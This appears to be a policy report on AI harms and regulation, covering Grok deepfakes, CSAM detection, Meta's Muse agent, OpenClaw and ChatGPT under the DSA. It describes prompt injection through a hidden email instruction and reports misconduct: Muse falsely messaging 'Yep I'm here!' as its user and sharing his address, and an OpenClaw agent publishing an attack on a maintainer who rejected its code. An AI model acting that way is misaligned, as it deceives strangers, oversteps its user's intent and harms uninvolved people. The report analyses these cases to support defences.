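Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case against X on 12 January. When X announced tighter limits, Ofcom called them "a welcome development" but kept the case open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), shows that it was still gathering evidence on 14 October and had issued no provisional finding. By then it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had also found that accounts without an age check could sometimes reach pornography on X, which X fixed when asked. If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is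 greater.

The European Commission's investigation under the DSA was also still open on 3 December, Vergnolle writes. She argues that if regulators cannot enforce the law in a case about CSAM, which is the most clearly illegal content, they will struggle with subjects such as disinformation. Her point is fair for the images of children, but most of the images showed adults, and whether a fake bikini picture of an adult breaks the law depends on the country.

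New European rules leave part of that gap open. Since 2 December, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate CSAM or realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities" without explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Companies can still sell image generators if they include adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

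Much of what Grok posted in January would probably fall outside the ban, because a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini shows neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. But a provider now has to prevent the worst images before it puts a system on the market. Regulators working under the earlier rules have spent almost a year examining what X did afterwards.

### How companies detect CSAM

Providers use three methods to find CSAM, depending on whether the material is a known file, a new image or text. For known files, they use hash matching. Anthropic explains on its help page *CSAM Detection and Reporting* that it calculates a perceptual hash of each image a user sends to Claude. This fingerprint changes little if someone resizes or slightly alters the image. Software compares the hash with NCMEC's list, and if it finds a match, Anthropic sends NCMEC the file and the account details.

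NCMEC's analysts look at a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list, so a match is strong evidence that a file is abuse material. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Such a list catches many images because fewer than half of the images that companies reported in 2025 were unique. One child's pictures have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

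Anthropic also notifies users when it reports them, and they can write back if they think it made a mistake. That is more than many people get after an ordinary ban. But the notice also warns guilty users, who may destroy other evidence before the police arrive.

A picture that Grok has just created won't be on any list of known images. To find new or generated images, a provider needs a classifier that detects whether an image is sexual and whether the person in it is a child. Both classifications are uncertain. The person may be a young-looking adult, and a parent may send a picture of a child's rash to ask whether to see a doctor.

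Suppose users upload 50 million ordinary photographs a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in 100,000. Without a human check, the company would send 500 false reports a day, each of which could send the police to an innocent person's home.

Text is the hardest type of content to judge. *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, by Potapov of the Tech Coalition (an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation), gives the example of an offender who has a chatbot write messages to blackmail a child. The messages may contain nothing explicit. Potapov recommends classifiers that look for patterns such as grooming or steady escalation across a conversation.

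Role-play raises a different problem because a story can depict explicit abuse without involving a real child. A survivor may write about what happened to them, and a novelist may need a scene that implies abuse. Reviewers have to consider what the user seems to want and whether the text could help someone approach a real child. They will disagree about some cases, much as Cisco's annotators did about non-violent crime.

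### What the companies' counts measure

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports and Anthropic sent 15,079. Only Anthropic shows how it found the material.

| Anthropic's reports, January–June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Hash matching | 12,614 |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 |
| Not explained | 254 |
| Total | 15,079 |

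About 84% of the reports concerned files that NCMEC already knew about. Users had uploaded this existing abuse material to Claude, so most of the reports were not about material that AI created.

OpenAI sent about eight times as many reports as Anthropic. ChatGPT has roughly five times as many weekly users as an outside estimate gives Claude monthly, which probably explains much of the difference. ChatGPT also generates images, which Claude doesn't do. OpenAI reports requests for CSAM as well as uploads, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, while Anthropic's categories cover mostly uploads. If one company reports a typed request that the other only refuses, their totals will differ even if their users behave identically.

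OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to TechStory. Abuse on ChatGPT cannot plausibly have grown 79-fold in a year, so OpenAI must have started looking harder, reporting more kinds of material, or both. New features also gave people more ways to upload pictures.

American law requires companies to report CSAM once they become aware of it, but using NCMEC's hash list is voluntary. A company that never scans its users' files can therefore publish a low number of reports and appear safe. More than 2,000 companies are registered to report to NCMEC, but only about 300 did so in 2025. A more useful comparison would show how many files each company scanned, what share it reported and how many of its reports NCMEC could pass to a particular police force.

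### A flood of reports

NCMEC receives these reports through its CyberTipline. In 2025 it received 21.3 million, containing 61.8 million files. Staff and software escalated about 53,000 reports, roughly one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, and useless reports make these harder to find.

In more than 10% of the reports from companies, NCMEC could not tell where the offence had happened and so could not send them to a local police force. More than half of the reports from xAI, Amazon AI Services and the chatbot company Character Technologies had this problem. NCMEC says reports from xAI and Amazon improved in early 2026.

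NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, but 1.1 million of them came from Amazon AI Services, which had scanned data for training AI models. Amazon's reports contained nothing that could lead police to an offender or a victim. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the remaining reports.

| Other AI-related reports in 2025 | At least |
|---|---|
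| Role of AI unclear | 200,000 |
| User engaged with or altered a CSAM file, with no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| User tried to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a prompt | 30,000 |
| CSAM found in training data | 12,000 |
| User generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |

NCMEC combines the second, third and fifth rows into a total of 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made CSAM. Most of those reports had no prompt to show what the user wanted, and some users may only have uploaded an old file. The two smaller categories contain the clearest evidence of people using AI to create abuse material. Their total of about 37,000 reports is serious, but it is a fortieth of the 1.5 million in the headline figure.

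Amazon was right to look for CSAM before training on the data, and the law probably left it little choice but to report what it found. But sending a million separate reports was a poor way to do it. A single file of hashes and web addresses would have given NCMEC as much information, and its staff could have used it to get the images taken down.

Police also need to know whether a picture shows a real child, because they may have to rescue one. Between 2023 and 2025, companies labelled just over 11,000 reported files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. An officer who takes a generated image for a photograph may spend weeks searching for a child who doesn't exist. The opposite mistake could leave a real child with an abuser. Even a generated image can involve a real victim. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children depicted in AI-made CSAM, often by offenders with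 direct access to them.

Some of the work falls on police outside the United States, since 77% of the reports in 2025 concerned users abroad. Low-quality reports may take up the time of forces with far fewer specialists than the FBI. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes common standards to make reports more useful to investigators. A minimum standard would help, as long as it doesn't encourage companies to hold back an incomplete report about a child in immediate danger.

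### Legal limits on testing

A company can normally test whether its model will do something dangerous by asking it to, but testing for child sexual abuse material this way can produce illegal images. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) concludes that developers, researchers and company representatives may be criminally liable, alongside the user, for what a model generates. Their liability may depend on the type of image, the provider's moderation policies and the model's intended purpose.

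In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn says American testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Arkansas exempts testing from its possession law, but the exemption gives no protection from stricter federal laws. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour from prosecution for companies that test responsibly. Newser reports that she compares the situation with computer security, where the US Justice Department protected good-faith researchers in 2022, after major hacks.

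One argument against a safe harbour is that offenders could claim to be testers and companies would accumulate illegal images. A law could address both problems by requiring advance approval, a record of every test and immediate deletion of the images.

In Britain, an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill allows approved companies and child-protection charities to test whether a model can generate CSAM before it is released, according to *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the child-protection organisation Thorn have written a safety protocol for this testing, which includes guidance for developers on addressing the weaknesses it reveals. When the amendment was announced, campaigners wanted testing to be mandatory, because a company that cares little about safety can skip it if it is optional.

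Even without such a law, companies can test related abilities. Potapov advises them to design tests that never deliberately prompt for CSAM or generate it. They can check whether the model recognises a child's age, blocks images of children uploaded with sexual requests and detects grooming in a fictional conversation. These tests provide weaker evidence than a direct attempt, because a model may pass them all and still fail when an offender combines requests in an untested way.

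The legal risk of testing is a poor excuse for what happened with Grok. An xAI employee could have uploaded a photograph of a consenting adult colleague and asked Grok to put her in a bikini. That test would have been legal, taken about a minute and exposed the problem before the public launch.

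## Agents that act for their users: Meta's Muse and OpenClaw

An agent that buys, sells and writes to people for its user can do harm through messages that look ordinary, whereas a classifier could have recognised many of the pictures Grok posted as harmful in themselves. Meta's agent Muse, for example, used a man's Facebook account to arrange for a stranger to come and buy a keyboard from him. The buyer waited outside a building in Toronto one evening in late September 2026, but the man was out and didn't know that anyone was coming.

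### What Muse does and how it works

Meta (2026) presents Muse as an agent for people with no technical experience. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms, send email, book travel and negotiate prices, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It also makes suggestions without being asked. For example, it can turn a recipe saved on Instagram into a shopping list. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) describes it as one of the first mass-market agents built by a major technology company.

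Meta released Muse on 8 September, though some reports give the date as 22 September. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) covered the announcement that day, and Amazon was already blocking Muse from its shop by 20 September. The later date may refer to a wider release. SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* reported that Muse was at first available only to adults in the United States, but the man in Toronto was using it before the end of the month.

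Azhar (2026) notes in *Your agent, whose interests?* that Muse soon became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States. By October it had 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada. That is under 1% of ChatGPT's weekly audience, and some of the account owners were probably only trying it out. But one account can produce dozens of actions a day without its owner typing anything.

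Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off part of Meta's cloud that works like a separate computer. The machine stores the user's data and login details, and Meta says no other user's agent can reach it. A second agent, called Sentinel, runs on the same machine but apart from Muse. Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and asks the user for permission when necessary. Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. When it buys something, the payment service Link can issue a card number that works only once.

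This design should prevent some serious failures. For instance, Muse cannot reveal a password it has never seen, even if someone tricks it. Sentinel also checks each action before it takes effect, but the check relies on the permissions the user has given. If those are too broad, an action the user would have refused can pass.

Meta also planned to introduce a version by the end of 2026 that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, so Meta's staff could not read the user's data or conversations. This would improve privacy, but it would also remove human review and weaken account-level monitoring, two of the layers of moderation that providers normally rely on. Fraudsters would get the same privacy as other users, and Meta would depend mainly on Sentinel and complaints from victims.

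OpenAI's dots, introduced at the end of September, also have their own computers in the cloud and keep working when the user is away, according to Grantham-Philips (2026) in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. People can use them in ChatGPT and in workplace services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Users can stop a dot and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but that doesn't automatically delete what the dot has already received.

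### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer, tested Muse by letting it handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. For one listing, a small wireless keyboard, Muse negotiated with a buyer, accepted what Robb later called a "lowball price", gave the buyer Robb's address and agreed to a pickup.

*Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times from a screenshot of Muse's report to Robb. The buyer arrived around 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27, Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account. The buyer waited another 11 minutes, left and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent the buyer an apology in Robb's name and offered to try again another day. Robb learned of this late that night and told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him.

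Early reports left it unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) rightly cautioned that Robb's screenshots couldn't settle the question. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a fuller account, written after Robb had reviewed the activity with Meta.

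| What Muse did | Whether Robb had authorised it |
|---|---|
| Answered questions about the keyboard | Yes, he had asked it to |
| Sent replies without asking each time | Yes, he had chosen "Allow Always" |
| Gave the buyer his address | The setting covered this, but he says he didn't realise |
| Accepted the offer | He expected Muse to ask first |
| Agreed to a pickup | He expected Muse to ask first |
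| Wrote that he was there | No, and it was untrue |

Robb had supplied the address himself as a pickup location. He then gave Muse standing permission to send Marketplace messages, which included a reply template containing the address. He had assumed that answering questions was separate from inviting a buyer to his building.

In Meta's first response, David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote that in similar cases the company had "consistently learned" that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Singleton later said that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb said the company intends to make the Marketplace permission prompt clearer.

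Meta's finding may well be correct, but it only means that Muse stayed within its settings. A professional tester of consumer technology misunderstood those settings, so many ordinary users probably would too. Meta also said at launch that Muse checks with users before sensitive actions such as sending an email. A Marketplace message that invites a stranger to someone's home is more sensitive than most emails. A clearer prompt will help, but a separate permission for pickups would help more.

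For another of Robb's listings, Muse apparently suggested that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, a mistake unrelated to confusing settings. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press without further comment.

No message in the keyboard sale broke a content rule. People on Marketplace routinely accept low offers, give out addresses and write "I'm here". A classifier that read only the text would have had no reason to flag any of it, and a human reviewer with the entire conversation would probably have approved it too. The last message was harmful because Robb was out, which no one could tell from the text. If he had been at home and expecting a visitor, the same message would have been helpful.

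The buyer, who had not agreed to any experiment, was also affected. He made a wasted trip and stood outside for more than 20 minutes, apparently believing he was writing to Robb. Robb and the buyer later made amends. Robb pointed out that the episode could have gone much worse if the stranger had turned up at the home of "someone more vulnerable".

### Controls for actions

Checks on wording don't help much here, so providers need controls on what an agent may do. The most basic control is a narrow permission. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, compares using an agent to giving someone "your keys and a to-do list", where the risk depends on which keys. Muse already lets users choose whether it may read their email or also send it. For Marketplace, Meta could offer separate permissions for answering questions, accepting offers, giving out an address and arranging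 a visit, and make each one expire when the item sells.

Users can withdraw a permission, but that doesn't erase the information the agent has already obtained. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card can read the card's whole transaction history within seconds. Granting a narrow permission at the start therefore protects users better than promising that they can change it later.

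Users also need some assurance that an agent stays within its permissions. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported that Muse had monitored the notifications on his Mac, including his private messages, without his permission. A Meta spokesperson said the feature is "entirely opt-in" and requires two separate settings, but Aten says he agreed to neither. Outsiders can't tell which of them is right. On 2 October, Apple announced new controls on such access in its Mac operating system, without naming any company. Controls in the operating system protect users better than an agent's own settings, because they work even if the agent's maker has made a mistake.

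A second control is to ask the user before a risky step. Course slides from UT Austin on agents that write software recommend asking whenever an action is both irreversible and reaches the outside world, and letting the agent do reversible work freely. Applied strictly, this rule would require Robb's approval for every reply, because nobody can unsend a message that a buyer has read. If the keyboard attracted 30 messages, he would have had to approve 30 replies, which might have been as much work as writing them himself. A more practical rule would cover only messages that reveal private information or commit the user to something. He might then have seen two or three prompts, including one about the visit.

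Spending limits work even when the user isn't watching the agent. If a user sets limits of $50 per purchase and $200 a month, the payment service can refuse anything above them, so the user can lose at most $200 a month. Link's single-use cards stop a dishonest shop from charging the same card number again, and its free returns on eligible purchases let users reverse some bad purchases. Users have no similar way to undo the disclosure of an address once a stranger has read it.

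Sellers could use the same kind of limit. A few lines of ordinary code could block any message with an offer below the seller's minimum. That would have prevented the $100 mistake without a better model.

Muse also keeps a log of everything it has done and plans to do. After the mistake, Robb and Meta needed this log to find out what had happened. But a log prevents harm only if the user reads it in time. Robb could perhaps have found the planned pickup there, but he had no reason to look. A notification that a buyer was coming that evening would have been more useful, because he could have cancelled.

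Finally, an agent can tell other people that it is an AI. If the messages had been labeled as written by Robb's AI agent, the buyer might have asked to hear from Robb before setting out. Meta was unusually well placed to add such a label because it runs both Muse and Marketplace. Labels do put the user at a disadvantage, because some buyers will bargain harder with software or try to trick it. That seems acceptable when the conversation could lead to two strangers meeting in person.

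An agent can affect the interests of people other than its user even when it works as intended. Rivera notes that an agent reading its user's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, though they may never have agreed to that. A permission screen cannot solve this because only the account's owner sees it.

### Whether users read what they approve

Permissions and confirmations work only if people pay attention to them, and older research on phones and browsers suggests that many don't. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions an app requested. In the survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

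Robb's mistake resembles the second result more than the first. He read the prompt and chose an option, but he didn't know how much it allowed. Asking him more often would not have corrected that misunderstanding unless the prompt had mentioned his address.

The design of a warning can make a large difference. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million security warnings in two web browsers. When warned about a problem with a site's encryption certificate, Chrome users continued to the site 70% of the time and Firefox users 33%. The browsers had different users and showed the warnings in different situations, so design doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the results show that people don't ignore every warning.

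Evidence from AI agents is newer and comes mostly from programmers. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the permission prompts they saw. Most of the requests were presumably fine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But a person who has clicked "yes" a hundred times in a row is likely to click it again without reading.

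Anthropic's answer was to have a second model approve routine actions and stop dangerous ones. In Anthropic's tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That sample is small, and it comes from programming, which differs from tasks such as selling keyboards. But Sentinel has a similar task, and Meta's launch announcement gives no error rate for it.

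A provider could measure users' attention directly. For example, Meta could occasionally show volunteers a harmless test prompt with an obvious mistake, such as a pickup at the wrong address, and count how many approve it. If half did, Meta would know that confirmation alone was not enough for home visits.

### Instructions from strangers

So far, the risk has come from an agent that misjudges what its user wants. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026) interviews Hed Kovetz, a security expert who also worries that outsiders could take advantage of agents. He would love to have one handle his email and bills, but he doesn't trust any product now on sale.

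The best-known way to exploit an agent is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page or message that the agent reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. One message contains a line of white text on a white background, which the user never sees, telling any AI system that reads it to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. The model receives the user's request and the email as parts of the same text, and it may treat both as instructions.

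Prompt injection defeats several layers of moderation. Filtering the user's request doesn't help, because the user has only asked for a summary. The usage policy applies to the account holder, who has done nothing wrong, so banning the account would punish the victim. The person who wrote the email may not use the provider's service at all. A successful attack can also go unnoticed, because the agent can forward the statement and then produce a normal summary.

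Agents that deal with the public are especially exposed to manipulation. Anyone with a Marketplace account could message Robb's agent, and a dishonest buyer could try to make it reveal when he would be away. Scam networks like those in OpenAI's threat reports, which now send the same text to a million phones, could send it to as many agents.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers an earlier version of the model behind Muse, acknowledges that that version, like many of its competitors, is susceptible to prompt injection when it works as an agent. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be completely solved, and compared it to scams against people.

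In Anthropic's published tests from August 2025, 23.6% of attacks on its browser agent succeeded without special defences, and 11.2% succeeded with them. In one attack, the agent deleted the user's messages after reading a fake email about security. By November 2025, with a newer model and better defences, the rate had fallen to about 1% against an automated attacker that adapted its attempts. The two tests were different, so the numbers don't measure the exact improvement. Later models may resist attacks better still.

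Even a 1% success rate for attacks is high for a consumer product. If 10 million agents each read one malicious message a month and 1% of the attacks worked, attackers would take control of 100,000 agents every month. They could also keep improving the message, because they lose almost nothing when an attempt fails.

For that reason, good defences assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what a hijacked agent can do. The UT Austin slides say that anything an agent reads can carry an injection, but an injection can do damage only if the agent has some way to act on it. A leak can't be undone the way a deletion can be with a backup, so the slides recommend giving the agent less data and controlling what it can send out. Sentinel is well placed to control what Muse sends because it sits between Muse and the internet. Standing permissions weaken this protection. If the user has already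 allowed every Marketplace reply, a hijacked agent can include private information in one without triggering a new request.

### OpenClaw and the attack on Scott Shambaugh

Meta can at least change Muse for everyone at once, or switch it off. No company has that power over OpenClaw, a free agent program that people install and run themselves. It became popular with programmers months before Muse appeared. Users connect it to a model of their choice, give it access to accounts, and write its standing instructions in text files. Nobody has to approve a new user, and there may be no log outside the owner's machine.

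In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the change because the project was reserving that simple task for human newcomers. The agent then searched through his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own status. It later posted an apology.

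Shambaugh described the attack on his blog. The person who had set up the agent later wrote to him anonymously and called the project a social experiment. This operator said they had not told the agent to attack Shambaugh and had not read the agent's post before it appeared. But the agent's instructions included directions not to back down and to push back when necessary. Outsiders have only the operator's account of how much the agent did on its own.

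The operator could have stopped the attack more easily than anyone else. Requiring the agent to ask before publishing anything about a named person would have left the decision to a human. The operator could also have removed the instruction to push back, or checked what the agent was doing. The agent kept running for six days after the post. Calling it an experiment is a weak excuse, because Shambaugh had never agreed to take part.

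The companies whose models the agent used had less chance to intervene. The operator said that the agent switched between models from several providers, so one provider might have received a request to look up a programmer's contributions and another a request for a critical essay about gatekeeping. A filter that blocked requests for harsh criticism would also block many legitimate ones. A model with the full context, including the rejected code, could reasonably have refused to write a personal attack, but an operator who dislikes such refusals can switch to an open model with no provider involved.

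GitHub, the site where programmers share code, hosted both the rejected change and the agent's blog. It could remove the post after a complaint, but by then people would have read it. GitHub's terms allow accounts for automated programs as long as a human accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what the account does. The rule holds the right person responsible, but a site can't do much to enforce it against someone it knows only by an email address. Requiring agents to be visibly labeled and holding their first few public posts for approval would have given GitHub a better chance of preventing the attack. Those measures would also slow down the many harmless programs that use the site.

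Few people outside programming would have paid much attention to this post, and Shambaugh had the skill and the audience to answer it. Someone applying for a job might not be able to answer such a post, especially if the employer's AI system found the accusation and repeated it. It is unclear how common such attacks are. In November, Matias (2026), a researcher looking for cases of harassment by agents, linked to Shambaugh's account and asked whether anyone was collecting examples. He expects both deliberate and unintentional harassment to become more common.

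### What receiving sites can do

Website operators can see what an agent does on their site, even when they don't know who made the agent or what its user asked for. They can slow down accounts that act too fast, ask for a new login before a payment, or offer agents a separate way to access the site, with its own limits. They can also try to block agents entirely, as Amazon has done.

Websites traditionally use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. The file lists programs by name and works only if they comply. Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that this couldn't work against Muse, because it gave no name that Amazon could list. Amazon relied on its conditions of use instead. From 20 September, people who sent Muse to its shop saw a notice that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the terms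 they had accepted.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove its shop from Muse and that Meta had declined. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and collects data from their accounts. Meta's secure storage addresses part of the complaint, but the passwords are still on a computer that Meta runs.

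Amazon has some good reasons for concern, because shops detect stolen accounts partly by noticing an unfamiliar device or unusual behaviour, and an agent logging in from a data centre can look much like a thief. Amazon also has a commercial interest in blocking agents, and complains that they bypass the personalised pages where it recommends products. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. A rule aimed only at security would allow agents that identify themselves and handle passwords safely.

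The main legal test is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had secretly entered customers' accounts. In March 2026, a federal court in California temporarily banned the assistant from Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit, the region's appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to show that the tool had "accessed" Amazon's servers in violation of computer hacking law.

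The decision depended on how Comet works, according to Yang's *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The assistant runs in the browser on the user's own computer. It takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Those servers never contact Amazon directly, so the court concluded that the user was the one visiting the shop. The judges also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

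The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Proving this could undermine the factual basis of the August decision. The appeals court ruled only on the temporary ban, so the lawsuit remains undecided.

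The ruling was preliminary and tied to one product's design, so Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes too far in taking it to mean that no statute lets shops and publishers bar agents. Muse runs on a machine in Meta's cloud, so a Meta computer contacts Amazon. Meta could argue that the machine is dedicated to one user and follows that user's wishes, but a court might well treat it differently from a browser on someone's laptop.

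Amazon could also enforce its conditions of use under contract law, but it was the customer who accepted them. Strict enforcement could mean closing the accounts of people who had only asked Muse to order dog food. Blocking the agent is milder, but it works only as long as Amazon can recognise it.

Letting shops block agents also discourages agents from identifying themselves, since that makes them easier to block. Lawmakers who want agents to identify themselves would therefore need to limit the reasons a large shop can use to refuse them. For example, they could let a shop refuse an agent that stores passwords unsafely or ignores spending limits, but not one that merely skips the shop's recommendations.

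## Legal duties at scale: ChatGPT under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for online services that carry or point to other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission, which supervises these largest services, designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". No chatbot had been designated under the DSA before (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

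The decision rests on user numbers that OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT's search feature. The feature averaged 11.2 million monthly EU users in its first reported period in 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, according to *ChatGPT search hits 41 million monthly active users in Europe* (Gülen, 2025). The average reached 159.1 million in the six months to March 2026. The European Commission's list of supervised services uses that figure, and lists 119 million users for Bing and 364 million for Google Search. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer average of 185.6 million for the six months to September. These figures exclude people who never use search, so ChatGPT's total EU audience must be larger.

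ChatGPT's new duties start at the end of December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from 31 August, "by January 2027". Stanciuc's news report gives the end of November, which is a month too early. In early December, ChatGPT therefore still had only the general duties that apply to search engines of any size.

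### Why a search engine

ChatGPT could have fitted two categories in the DSA, online platform and search engine. An online platform stores information at a user's request and makes it available to the public. A private ChatGPT conversation does not meet this definition, because nobody else can see it. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT does this whenever it looks something up on the web, even if it answers in prose instead of a list of links.

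Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is both a search engine and a platform. Paying users can build their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, and publish them in a directory that any registered user can search. The directory looks much like a platform. But search was the easier case to prove, because its published user count was more than three times the threshold, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use custom GPTs.

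The platform label might also have helped OpenAI in court, though it would probably not have been enough to protect the company. Platforms are generally not liable for a user's post until they know it is illegal. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its replies were someone else's content. That worry is reasonable, but the exemption covers information that users provide, and legal scholars whom Lorente and Gardhouse cite point out that the model produces the text of a reply.

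### What the duties would require of a chatbot

OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its service every year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The law lists the risks to consider, including illegal content, harm to minors, damage to users' physical or mental health, and effects on elections and fundamental rights. OpenAI would need to study how ChatGPT's replies change during a long conversation about suicide, or how many children its age prediction treats as adults, whereas a social network would mostly study how posts spread. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that OpenAI should examine which news sources ChatGPT cites, because the law also lists media pluralism.

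The company must then reduce the risks it finds with proportionate measures. Marco Bassini, a law scholar at Tilburg University, writes in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that these could include emergency mechanisms for users in immediate danger. OpenAI already has some, such as crisis referrals and trusted contacts. It can now weaken a voluntary safeguard at will, but under the DSA it would have to be able to defend that decision to the Commission.

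Independent auditors must check OpenAI's compliance every year. Besides reading policies and interviewing staff, they would need to test ChatGPT itself, for example by holding long simulated conversations with it and comparing the results with OpenAI's own safety scores. They would have to work quickly, because OpenAI replaces its models so often that an audit could easily describe a model no longer in use.

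Researchers vetted by a regulator can request internal data to study the listed risks, and other researchers may collect whatever is publicly accessible on the service. Access to public data is valuable on a social network but much less useful on ChatGPT, where almost everything is private. Vetted researchers could ask for statistics instead of transcripts, such as the share of conversations about self-harm in which ChatGPT gave details it should have withheld. Vetted access has started slowly elsewhere. PPC Land (2026) reports that applicants withdrew six of the eight requests that Germany's regulator had received by the end of 2025.

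OpenAI must also publish transparency reports twice a year instead of once, along with the results of its risk assessments and audits. Because ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe in August, OpenAI will need a public archive of them.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, but it works slowly. It designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal products. On the same timetable, a first fine for ChatGPT would come in the summer of 2028. By 6 November 2026, the Commission had listed no action against ChatGPT beyond the designation.

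### Private chats and agents

Most of the harm in the ChatGPT cases arose in private conversations. Lawmakers finished the DSA in 2022 and had in mind content that one person publishes and others see. The most important open question about the designation is whether the new duties apply to private chats. The Commission had not yet published the full decision, which might answer it.

The argument that these duties cover ChatGPT's chat function as well as its search function starts from the wording of the law. A designated company must assess risks from its service and from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is such a system. The European Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and said that the designation lets it investigate "any related system" where applicable. It also designated ChatGPT by name, without limiting the decision to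 search. OpenAI's own DSA reports already cover the chat interface.

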